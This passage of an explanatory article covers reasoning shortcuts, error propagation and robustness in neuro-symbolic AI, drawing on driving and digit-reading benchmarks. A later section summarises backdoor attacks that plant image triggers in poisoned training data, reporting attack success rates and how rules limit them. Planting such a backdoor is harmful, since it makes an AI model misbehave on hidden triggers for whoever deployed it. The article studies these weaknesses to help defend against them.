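That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that preserve every label. One is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, M concept vectors that lead to the same label multiply the count by Mᴹ, so the count grows very quickly. Adding the "green light" concept, which this rule ignores, gives eight situations, two that lead to "go" and six that lead to "stop". If all eight occurred in training, 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 mappings would preserve the labels.

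Gaps in the data also increase the number of possible mappings. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can record anything for that situation, and the 27 mappings become 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Nine of them would make the car go the first time it met a pedestrian at a red light.

These counts do not give the probability that a network will learn a shortcut, because training does not pick one of the 27 mappings at random. A task with many shortcuts may still produce a network with the right concepts.

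However, if each recorded concept can depend only on its own true value, so that "pedestrian" depends only on whether a pedestrian is present, then only the intended mapping gives the correct answer in every scene. In the empty scene, the network must record neither concept, so "pedestrian" has to be 0 whenever there is no pedestrian, and "red light" has to be 0 whenever there is no red light. In a scene with only a pedestrian, "red light" is therefore 0, and the car stops only if "pedestrian" is 1. By the same argument, "red light" must be 1 when the light is red.

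But this restriction assumes most of what the training was supposed to achieve. If each output must respond to a single kind of thing but nothing specifies which kind, the network can again swap the two names. To prevent this, somebody has to specify which part of the image each concept refers to. That is easy when a task supplies two handwritten digits as separate pictures. For BDD-OIA's street scenes, Marconato and colleagues note that it requires outlines around the objects. People have seldom drawn these outlines, and automatic detectors introduce errors when they produce them.

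Even a network that processes each digit separately can reach correct answers from wrong readings. If the task is to say whether two binary digits differ, the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still be right every time. The same swap would cause errors if the task were to add the digits, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums. For tasks like addition, where one digit reader handles each picture separately, a 2023 theorem summarised by Marconato and colleagues limits how often the digits can be wrong. As the error in the sums approaches zero, the error in the digits is at most a constant times the kth root of the error in the sums, where k is the number of digits. This limit is loose. With two digits, if 1% of sums are wrong, the limit on the digit error is 10% times that constant.

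### When the rule changes

The shortcut becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the concepts with a new rule. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, engineers install the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the road. Suppose the network has swapped the names "red light" and "pedestrian", and the ambulance meets a pedestrian where there is no red light. The network outputs "red light: 1, pedestrian: 0". The inference layer applies the new rule correctly, and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. At a red light on an empty road, the network outputs "pedestrian: 1", and the ambulance stops unnecessarily.

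The 27 mappings were indistinguishable under the old rule but now lead to different actions. Fifteen make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Eight never do that but make it wait at an empty red light. Only four, including the intended one, give the right action every time.

The log of the accident would contain "emergency: 1, red light: 1, pedestrian: 0, go". The network produced these values, and anyone can check that they lead to "go" under the new rule. The log accurately records the computation, but an investigator will read "red light" as a statement about the street. To find the mistake, the investigator has to compare the log with the stored image.

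The logs from the ordinary car were just as misleading. Each time it stopped for a pedestrian, the recorded reason was a red light. An engineer could check that explanation by setting "red light" to 0 and rerunning the system, and the action would change to "go". This counterfactual test would correctly show that the symbol caused the stop, but the engineer would probably also conclude, wrongly, that the car had seen a red light. Because the car was behaving correctly, nobody had much reason to look at the images.

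The same problem affects formal verification, in which engineers try to prove that a system always has some property. They might prove that the car stops whenever a pedestrian is in the road. If the definition of "pedestrian" comes from a network with a shortcut, the proof applies only to whatever that network classifies as a pedestrian.

### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues think these systems can still be usable when they contain shortcuts. If people need only correct actions on familiar kinds of data, a network with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without. Its outputs still comply with the rules, since the inference layer enforces them whatever the concepts mean. The shortcut may make no practical difference to an owner who never changes the rules or reads the log.

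This is a fair reply for an ordinary car on ordinary roads, but it gives up the main advantage advocates claim for hybrids. The guarantee of compliance is also weaker than it sounds. It covers only the recorded concepts, so the ambulance complied with its rule even when it drove at the pedestrian.

A network can satisfy a rule without learning what the rule was meant to help it learn. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) describes a digit-reading task in which the training data has no labels for 6. Instead, a rule requires that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original must be a 6. The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a turned image as a 9. The rule then never applies, and the network never learns what a 6 looks like.

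### Is the network, the rule or the data at fault?

An engineer investigating the ambulance would probably start with the rule, since it changed last. The ambulance stops for the pedestrian if the engineer restores the old rule, but it also stops if the engineer keeps the new rule and sets "pedestrian" to 1. Because both changes remove the failure, the engineer cannot tell from these tests whether to attribute it to the rule or the network.

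The new rule is hard to call defective, because it describes what an ambulance should do. Localisation traces the fault to the network, because the network's output "red light: 1" is the first false value in the trace. Yet the network's only specification was to produce concepts that lead to the right actions, and it met that specification perfectly.

It is equally hard to blame the training data. The data is sometimes clearly at fault, as in another of Marconato and colleagues' examples, where a network learns to read digits from just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out every wrong reading. The first settles the reading of 5, which then settles 3 and 4, and 3 settles 2. But the driving data already included all four combinations with correct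 labels, so more of the same data would have changed nothing.

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts a task has: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the training objective, and the range of mappings the network can learn. A suitable change to any of them might have prevented the accident, so the list can be used to find several possible repairs but not to identify a single cause.

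The most plausible fault is the engineers' decision to train the network on actions alone and then reuse its concepts without checking them. No execution trace records that decision. The resulting error was present every time the ordinary car met a pedestrian, but it caused no failure until the rule changed.

### What the measurements show

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a set of tasks for studying the problem. The suite contains arithmetic with handwritten digits, logic puzzles with coloured shapes, and two driving tasks. In one driving task, the full BDD-OIA, a system chooses among four actions using about 20 related concepts. The other, SDD-OIA, uses artificial 3D street scenes, so researchers can create unfamiliar situations on purpose.

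In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested how well a system recognised concepts on three of these tasks. They trained DeepProbLog, the language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic, without concept labels. In MNIST-EvenOdd, where the system sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums, it identified 8% of the digits correctly, about as many as random guessing would. In Kand-Logic, a puzzle about patterns of shapes and colours, it got 39% of the concepts right. On BDD-OIA, its concept F1 score, which penalises both missed concepts and false alarms, was 0.08 out of 1.

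Collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never uses, was 0.67 for the digits, so the network used only about a third of the available values. On BDD-OIA it was 0.82. Collapse matters for tracing because it removes information from the log. An engineer who discovers that a network has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" can swap the names back in the log, but if the network records "red light" for both, renaming can't recover the difference.

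A low concept score alone doesn't establish a shortcut, because a network that also got the final answers wrong would score badly too. On Kand-Logic, Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that improving the concepts significantly improved the final answers. The original system must have been getting many of those answers wrong, so its 39% concept score reflects ordinary failure as well as any shortcuts. Establishing a shortcut requires both scores from the same trained system, showing that nearly all the final answers are correct and most of the concepts are wrong.

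Marconato and colleagues cite about ten papers in which systems trained in standard ways learned shortcuts, and conclude that shortcuts occur naturally on benchmarks. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often this happens in real applications. Several rsbench tasks restrict the training data in ways that guarantee shortcuts exist, so results on them are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are elsewhere.

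### Checking the rules before training

Since shortcuts depend partly on the rules, engineers can look for them before training. The rsbench suite includes countrss, a program that builds a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the mappings that preserve the labels, then estimates the number of solutions. Counting them exactly by hand is impractical for most tasks because the number of possible mappings grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts. The formula stays manageable only under the assumption that the network processes each object separately, so the true count may be much higher for a network that processes a whole street scene at once.

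Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, instead want to know whether a set of rules allows any shortcut at all. One of their examples has four network outputs that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3. If every output must have a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules. A label for the second output leaves two of them, and a label for the first then leaves one. (The paper says that the first label leaves four, which is the number without the requirement that the digits differ.)

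A quick test for shortcuts is to take a valid assignment, swap two of its values, and see whether the result is also valid. If it is, the rules fail the test because they allow a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule set must pass this test to be free of shortcuts, but that passing doesn't guarantee it. For example, suppose the only rule for traffic lights is that amber follows green, red follows amber, and green follows red. Swapping any two colour names breaks the rule. But a network can call green "amber", amber "red" and red "green" and still satisfy it.

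They therefore provide a program that searches for every alternative assignment, and another that adds rules until only the intended one remains. They also show that deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The number of labels needed to settle the meanings grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives in favourable cases, but in the worst case someone may have to label every output on which the alternatives disagree.

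By default, the analysis considers only one-to-one assignments, which leaves out collapse. This makes a real difference in MNIST-Half, a digit task with four training sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Using only the digits 0 to 4, three assignments satisfy them all:

- the intended one
- one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3
- one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2

Both wrong assignments give two digits the same name, so a check limited to one-to-one assignments would find no shortcut here. The checking program can also search for assignments that are not one-to-one, and an engineer should switch that option on, given how much collapse Andolfi and Giunchiglia measured.

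Takemura and Inoue use MNIST-Half to test a remedy that ties each network output to a single logical statement. They report significantly fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods on variants of the digit task. But the rules in their example do much to prevent the shortcuts. These rules treat a sum of 5 as a violation unless the network reads the first digit as 2 and the second as 3. They therefore specify the digits as well as the sum, which is close to labelling the concepts.

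### Concept labels and extra tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues consider concept labels the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. In the driving example, labeling the concepts in the images that show only a pedestrian reduces the 27 mappings to nine. Also labeling the images with only a red light leaves three, and adding labels for the images with both leaves one.

Marconato and colleagues are more cautious, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the rest wrong. In the worst case, certainty requires labels for every combination. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, although many can't occur on a real street. Marconato and colleagues also report, in an overview of published results, that concept labels failed to remove all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but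 they sometimes get basic visual concepts wrong.

Concept labels help even less when the system has to learn its rules as well as its concepts. It can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still answer correctly. Marconato and colleagues report that, in this setting, training with concept labels can produce accurate concepts without recovering the correct rules.

Engineers can also train one network on several tasks that share concepts. If they trained it on ordinary and emergency driving together, only the four mappings that fit both rules would remain. All four get "pedestrian" right in every scene. The three unintended ones get "red light" wrong only when a pedestrian is also present, so the ambulance would be safe, but its log would not be fully reliable.

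Adding a task can rule out unintended readings, but how many it rules out depends on the task. The two sums in the earlier example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, allow 60 readings of the four digits. If the network must also say whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, 15 readings remain. If it must give the product instead, four remain, because exchanging 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues say that the product leaves only the intended reading, but that requires the comparison as well. On a real driving task, it is much less obvious which extra task would help, and each one needs its own labels.

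### Prototypes

Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and the prototype for a concept is the average position of a few labelled examples of it. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept. During training, the network must both satisfy the rules and place images near the right prototypes.

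Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. "Redrawing" requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which discourages it from giving two digits the same concept value. "Spreading" rewards the network for using all the concept values. The partial labels covered every image of a 4 or a 9 but no other digits. The figures are concept F1 scores for the three systems described earlier.

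| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Redrawing | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spreading | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Partial labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Spreading and partial labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Prototypes, which needed just one labelled image of each digit, were the only remedy that worked for all three systems. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the partial labels took far more work but gave no information about eight of the digits.

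On Kand-Logic, the prototypes added little. DeepProbLog reached 94% concept accuracy with them and 92% when the researchers instead pretrained its network on labelled examples and more than 150 altered copies of them. The method also needs an example of every concept. When one concept had no examples, the F1 score on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65, and when two had none, it fell to 0.42.

The driving task was much harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled the concepts in 126 BDD-OIA images, and prototypes raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.16. This gain is smaller than the reported spreads of ±0.13 and ±0.15, although they describe it as significant, and 0.16 is still very poor. Collapse fell considerably, from 0.82 to 0.35. A standard DeepProbLog model that used the same labelled images got worse at the concepts as the researchers added more images without concept labels. Ordinary training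 data can apparently undo what a model learns from a few concept labels.

The theory behind prototypes assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster. This is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for street scenes, where a pedestrian may fill only a small corner of an image that otherwise looks like one without a pedestrian.

### Making the ambiguity visible

If engineers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system show which concepts are unreliable. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues introduced bears, a method that trains a group of concept extractors and encourages them to find different mappings. When shown a pedestrian, one extractor may output "pedestrian" and another "red light", but both lead to "stop". The averaged record then gives each concept a probability of 0.5 and "stop" a probability of 1. For "green light", where the extractors agree, the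 average stays close to 0 or 1. Marconato and colleagues say that five to ten extractors are enough in practice.

The usual single extractor cannot represent this uncertainty because it treats the concepts as independent. If it assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the inference layer calculates 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for "stop". Training then penalises the network for the uncertain action and pushes it towards confident concept predictions, whether or not they are correct. The group avoids this because each extractor produces its own action before the averaging.

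Unlike a confident wrong value, the 0.5 lets an engineer see that the concept shouldn't be relied on in an explanation or a new rule, and which images are worth paying someone to label. In experiments that Marconato and colleagues describe, choosing images this way reduced the number of concept labels needed. Agreement within the group is weaker evidence, since the extractors may all have learned the same wrong meaning.

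## When do errors grow as they pass between components?

Whether a wrong concept value causes a failure depends on what later components do with it. When the network missed a pedestrian at a red light, the car still stopped, because the rule required only a pedestrian or a red light. Other rules pass on almost every mistake. Some designs turn a slight error into a completely different action, let one false fact support dozens of conclusions, or make two components fail at the same time.

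### Errors in series

Suppose three components run one after another, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are then right in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7% of runs. With ten such components, the figure drops to 59.9%.

These figures are the shares of runs with no error in any component, and they match the system's success rate only if every error spoils the output. If the third component repairs half of the bad inputs it receives, the system succeeds in about 90.4% of runs instead of 85.7%. The calculation also overstates failure when the components tend to fail on the same inputs. In the extreme case, all three fail on the same difficult 5%, and the system succeeds in the other 95% of runs.

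*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit the simple calculation closely. In one task, a neural network read handwritten digits and a program added them, using Scallop, a language that connects neural networks to logic rules. With two digits, 98.6% of the sums were right. If reading errors are independent and each one spoils the sum, the network read 99.3% of single digits correctly, which predicts 97.9% correct sums for three digits and 96.5% for five. The measured figures were 97.8% for three, and 96.3% or 96.8% for five, depending on a setting. The researchers trained a separate network for each version, so some of this agreement may be luck.

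Addition is close to the worst case, because a sum is right only if every digit is right or the errors happen to cancel. In another task, the program counted how many of the digits were a 3 or a 4, so reading a 7 as a 1 did no harm. With five digits, the counting program was wrong 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, and the adding program 3.2% to 3.7%. Both systems used the same network design, so the difference probably comes mostly from how many reading errors leave each program's answer unchanged.

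### Thresholds

A threshold can turn a small error into a different decision. In the driving example, the car stops when the probability of "stop" reaches 0.5. With "pedestrian" at 0.2 and "red light" at 0.38, that probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.504, so the car stops. If "red light" falls to 0.37, the probability of "stop" becomes 1 − 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.496, and the car does not stop.

With the same threshold, a much larger error can have no effect. Any "red light" score above 0.375 stops this car, so it still stops if an error lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4. An engineer who searches the records for the biggest errors could therefore miss the ones that changed the car's behaviour.

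Where the system applies the threshold also matters. The car compares only the final probability with 0.5, which is why it stopped on the empty road where both concepts scored 0.4. If the engineers converted each concept's score to "yes" or "no" before applying the rule, both would become "no" and the car would go.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) presents a program for checking how close a hybrid is to such a tipping point. The program takes an image and a limit on how much each pixel value may change, then calculates a range that is certain to contain every probability the system could output for the altered images. If the whole range lies on the right side of the threshold, no change within the limit can alter the result.

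They first applied this to sums of handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.001 per pixel. The program could guarantee a stable, correct answer for 90.6% of sums with two digits, 86.2% with three, 81.3% with four and 78.3% with five. These figures are again roughly consistent with accumulation. If each digit is safe 95.2% of the time, which gives 90.6% for two digits, the longer sums should come to 86.2%, 82.1% and 78.1%. A faster version of the method guaranteed only 76.7% of the five-digit sums. Manginas and colleagues explain that this version's errors compound in larger rule systems, by which they mean that the calculated ranges become too wide, not that the hybrid makes more mistakes.

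Their second test used dashcam images. One network detected red lights and stationary cars ahead, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rules required the car to brake for either hazard and to do exactly one of the two actions. The system's output was the probability that the networks' combined predictions obeyed these rules. For example, suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.6 to "red light", 0.8 to "car in front" and 0.7 to "brake". The rules hold if the car brakes, or if it accelerates and neither hazard is present, so the output is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

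| Largest change per pixel | Images with a guaranteed result |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The last row doesn't show that any image failed, because the method often can't guarantee stability for a system that is in fact stable, though it never gives a false guarantee. Manginas and colleagues attribute most of the lost precision here to the networks, which were large compared with the two rules. They didn't test the networks without the rules, so the experiment can't show whether the symbolic part made the system more or less stable.

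### One false fact, many conclusions

So far, each error has affected a single output, but a rule base can use one fact many times. From "the light is red", a larger driving system might conclude that it must stop, that cross traffic has right of way, and that the cars behind will slow down. If each conclusion then leads to three more, one false fact supports a total of three conclusions after one step, 12 after two and 39 after three. Some of these may be true for other reasons, but the system no longer has good grounds for them.

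A contradiction is worse. In classical logic, two contradictory statements entail every other statement. Suppose a rule base contains both "the light is red" and "the light is not red". The proof that the bridge ahead is closed takes three steps:

1. The light is red, so it is true that the light is red or the bridge is closed.
2. The light is not red.
3. So the bridge is closed.

The same steps prove that the bridge is open. A classical theorem prover that receives both facts can therefore prove any conclusion. Simple rule engines usually avoid this because they can't derive negated facts, but they may use "red light" and "green light" together without detecting the conflict.

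Paraconsistent logics block the proof. Some of them allow a statement to be both true and false. "The light is red or the bridge is closed" can then be true merely because "the light is red" is true, even though "the light is red" is also false. The third step no longer follows, so the contradiction doesn't spread to unrelated conclusions. But the reasoner also loses this kind of step where it would have been harmless and useful, and a false fact that contradicts nothing can still spread.

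Probabilistic reasoning limits the damage differently, by letting a rule lower the probability of a situation without forbidding it. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares such soft rules with hard ones. A hard rule excludes every situation that violates it, while a soft rule multiplies the situation's probability by e^(−βλ), where λ is the rule's weight and β sets the strength of all the rules together.

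Their example has a red light, a green light, a rule that the two cannot be on together, and a car that stops only for red. Suppose a wrong rule is added, saying that one of the lights must be on, and the car reaches a stretch of road with no traffic lights. The network correctly gives each light a probability of only 0.05. The table shows each situation's weight after the rules are applied. Both rules are soft, with βλ = 1, so each violation multiplies the weight by 0.368.

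| Situation | Network alone | Both rules hard | Both rules soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither light | 0.9025 | 0 | 0.332 |
| Red only | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Green only | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Both lights | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "stop" after rescaling | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The wrong hard rule excludes the true situation, so the car must choose between two unlikely ones. If the network had given both lights a probability of exactly 0, all four weights would be zero and the system would have no answer. The soft rule only raises the probability of "stop" from about 0.05 to 0.11.

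Song and Hoehndorf prove a general version of this. If mistakes in the rules change a situation's total penalty by at most ε, the logarithm of its probability under the rules changes by at most 2βε. Hard rules have no such limit, because a single wrong one can rule out something that really happens. Training can then fail too, since the network no longer gets a signal that would correct it.

The limit is reassuring only if the weights are small. With βλ = 5, the wrong soft rule in the example raises the probability of "stop" to 0.47, almost as high as with the hard rule. The system can also override a soft rule that is correct, which may be unacceptable if the rule concerns pedestrians. Song and Hoehndorf therefore keep rules hard when the way the data arose guarantees them, such as the rule that a written digit has exactly one value, and soften rules that experts supplied.

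### Shared causes

Engineers often add a second detector in case the first one fails. If each detector misses 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose fog is present 5% of the time and blinds both detectors. Each still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% outside fog, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 = 0.10. If the detectors are independent in clear weather, both miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3% of the time, more than five times the earlier figure. About 95% of these joint misses occur in fog. Testing each detector separately would not reveal this common-cause failure, because each still scores 90%.

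So if a shared cause makes components fail on the same inputs rather than different ones, a system that runs them in series, and needs all of them to be right, fails less often, but a system that uses them as backups, and needs only one to be right, fails more often.

In a hybrid system, one network often predicts several concepts from the same camera image, so glare can hide a pedestrian and a red light together. An inference layer that treats these predictions as independent will then calculate the wrong probability that both are present, even if each separate score is reasonable on average.

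*CPUNeSy* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a safeguard in a system that combines language models with a solver. The system compares two results for each query and answers only if they agree. The experiment tested five language models with the same 240 queries, prompts and solver.

| Language model | Queries answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 97.1% | 100% |
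| Weaker model from the same family | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| GLM | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| QW | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| DS | 91.7% | 83.6% |

With GLM, the check withheld 15 answers because the results disagreed, and it let through only two wrong answers. The percentages for DS imply that the check withheld about 20 answers and let through about 36 wrong ones for which both results were wrong in the same way. The DS and QW answers were about as accurate as those from the neural methods used for comparison. The experiment shows that agreement is good evidence only when the two results tend to be wrong on different queries, but it doesn't identify what caused the shared errors.

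### Corrections and retraining

Errors can also build up over months as engineers change the system. If they change one input to a learned model and retrain it, the model may give different weight to all its other inputs. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). The paper concerns machine learning systems in general and relies on engineering experience, not experiments.

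A hand-written rule is less fragile because retraining the network doesn't change its text. But people choose rules and thresholds to suit the network's current scores, so retraining can still make them wrong.

Sculley and colleagues also warned about correction cascades. A team has a model that almost fits its problem, so it adds a second component to correct the model's output, and later perhaps a third to correct the second. Each correction takes less work than building a new model. After a while, nobody can improve the first model without disrupting the corrections that depend on it.

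For example, suppose a network scores "pedestrian" too high at night, giving an empty road 0.5 and a pedestrian 0.95. With "red light" at 0.1, the probability of "stop" on an empty road is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, so the car stops. An engineer adds a rule that subtracts 0.3 from "pedestrian" after dark. The empty road now gets 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.65, and the car stops only for the pedestrian. A year later, another team retrains the network on night images, and it gives empty roads 0.1 and pedestrians 0.7. The car would behave correctly with these scores, but the old rule is still in place. It lowers the pedestrian's score to 0.4, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, and the car drives on. This is another non-monotonic error, and anyone tracing it has to know why the rule was added.

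Retraining can also feed a system's mistakes back into it. Suppose a network recognises 90% of pedestrians, and engineers train each new version on images labelled by the previous one. If every version repeats the omissions in its labels and misses a tenth of the remaining pedestrians, recognition falls to 81% in the second version and 73% in the third. This is a pessimistic case, because networks often learn to ignore random labelling mistakes, though they are less likely to ignore a consistent omission, such as pedestrians at dusk. Testing each version against the previous version's labels would hide most of the decline, so the engineers need some labels that did not come from the system.

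Training can also carry errors in the other direction, from the rules to the network. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* gives an example from CLUTRR, a test about family relationships in short stories. A pretrained model extracted the relationships correctly, but the reasoning program was too limited to reach the right answer. Another network, trained through the program, got the answer right by inventing the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son. The record therefore showed a false fact from the network, even though the defect was in the program.

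### When rules block an error

Rules can also stop errors. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* by corrupting networks with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small mark or distortion, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them false labels. The trained network then works normally except on images that contain the trigger.

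The experiments compared DeepProbLog hybrids with ordinary networks that had the same image-processing layers but learned the final step from data instead of using rules. The attacker altered 10% of the training examples but could not change the rules. The table shows how often adding a small patch to an image produced the attacker's intended output, counting only images the system handled correctly without the patch.

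| Task | Output the attacker wanted | Network alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | Forward and stop together | 99.7% | 0% |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 13 | 59.9% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Addition | 13 | 99.9% | 10.1% |

The hybrid never output driving forward and stopping at the same time, because the rules forbid that combination, but the rules gave no real protection against "forward" alone, which they permit.

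In the arithmetic tasks, the system combines one handwritten digit with a number that the attacker cannot change. When the task is multiplication, the attacker can never produce 13, because no two single digits have that product, but can always produce 0 by making the network read the marked digit as 0. When the task is addition, a trigger that always makes the network read 5 produces 13 only if the other number is 8, which happens about one time in ten. Corallo and colleagues define a target's reachability as the highest share of inputs that a fixed reading can direct to it. An engineer can calculate reachability from the rules and the mix of inputs before training anything. In the experiments, the average success of the attacks never exceeded reachability for any target.

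The test behind the table counts only the particular output that the attacker wanted, so the hybrid's answers may still have been wrong where the figure is low. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the protection mostly disappeared. The patch then succeeded against the adding hybrid in 92.6% of cases, compared with 98.4% for the network alone. A different trigger, which slightly warps the image, succeeded more often against the hybrid (86.4%) than against the network alone (55.6%). The exception was multiplication, where the hybrid did much better. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to multiplication's many possible outputs, which make it harder for the attack to learn a consistent set of false answers.

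Examining the hybrids' internals showed that the networks had learned to recognise the trigger even when the attack failed. The rules had blocked the error's effect but left the error in place, so the attack might start to work if engineers later relaxed the rules.

### When the symbolic part helped or harmed

Richards and colleagues tested more tasks and a different kind of attack. They compared Scallop hybrids with networks that had most of the same structure but no rules. A program with full access to each system, including any rules, searched for small input changes that would make the system fail. In the table, "accuracy lost" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. The ranges cover hybrids that considered different numbers of possible proofs.

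| Task | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, hybrid | Accuracy lost, network alone | Accuracy lost, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31% | 7–9% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Classify objects (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60% | 68–79% |
| Recognise spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66% | 81–87% |
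| Find connected dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71% | 97–99% |

The counting task is the best evidence that rules can help, because both systems did it well before the attack. The network alone barely learned to add five digits, so its collapse on that task is weak evidence about robustness. Counting results were similar under ordinary disturbances such as fog and blur, where the network lost 28% of its accuracy and the hybrid lost 13% to 15%. In both arithmetic tasks, the program performed a known operation exactly, while the network alone had to learn it from examples and could learn it badly.

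On the leaf and speech tasks, the rules described each class through intermediate concepts, such as the shape and edge of a leaf or the sounds in a word. Attacks harmed these hybrids more than the plain networks. Richards and colleagues don't establish why, but one plausible reason is that changing a single concept can be enough to turn one class into another, so an attacker has less to change. Ordinary image disturbances affected the leaf hybrids about as much as the plain network, so the extra weakness may appear only under deliberate attack.

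In the Pathfinder task, the system has to decide whether a line joins two dots. The hybrid was supposed to find the dots and the pieces of line, then use rules to determine whether the dots were connected. The researchers plotted its symbols and found that the network had instead set up the same simple circuit for every image and switched one dot on or off to give the answer. This reasoning shortcut made the entire decision depend on one value.

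An exact symbolic step also seems to help in systems that use language models. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tested LINC, a method in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a prover solves it. The experiment changed the problems' content without changing whether the conclusions followed. LINC's accuracy changed by less than 5% with each of five language models, and none of the differences were statistically significant. When the models instead reasoned step by step in words, accuracy was similarly stable for only three of the five. But the study measured robustness as the difference in accuracy between the original and changed problems, so a method that did equally badly on both would score as perfectly robust.

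Other experiments corrupted the facts or the prior knowledge directly. In *Learning for Long-Horizon Planning via Neuro-Symbolic Abductive Imitation* (2024), a system that learned tasks with the help of logical goals was tested on picking up objects and putting blocks in bowls. It still did better than purely data-driven methods when only 75% of its symbols were right. Wrong symbols did lower its performance, but the system also learned from demonstrations, so it didn't depend on the logic alone.

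*Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) reports similar tolerance in a system that is not strictly neuro-symbolic. Its prior knowledge consists of approximate hints that inputs in one region should give outputs in another. When some hints were shifted at random and others deleted, in 35 of 36 conditions the model still did better than one trained only on data. Neighbouring hints overlap, which may explain why a few bad ones did little harm. A logical rule base often has no such overlap. If only one rule requires stopping for pedestrians, no other rule makes up for losing it.

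Tolerance of this kind can also end abruptly. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) tested how well a system could infer an unknown operation, such as addition or multiplication, as the observed facts became noisier. Performance stayed roughly level at first, then dropped sharply between noise levels of 0.5 and 0.7 for addition and between 0.7 and 0.8 for multiplication. An engineer who watched only the final answers would have seen little change as the facts got worse, so when the answers failed, the latest small increase in noise would have looked like the cause.

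## What have investigations of real accidents found?

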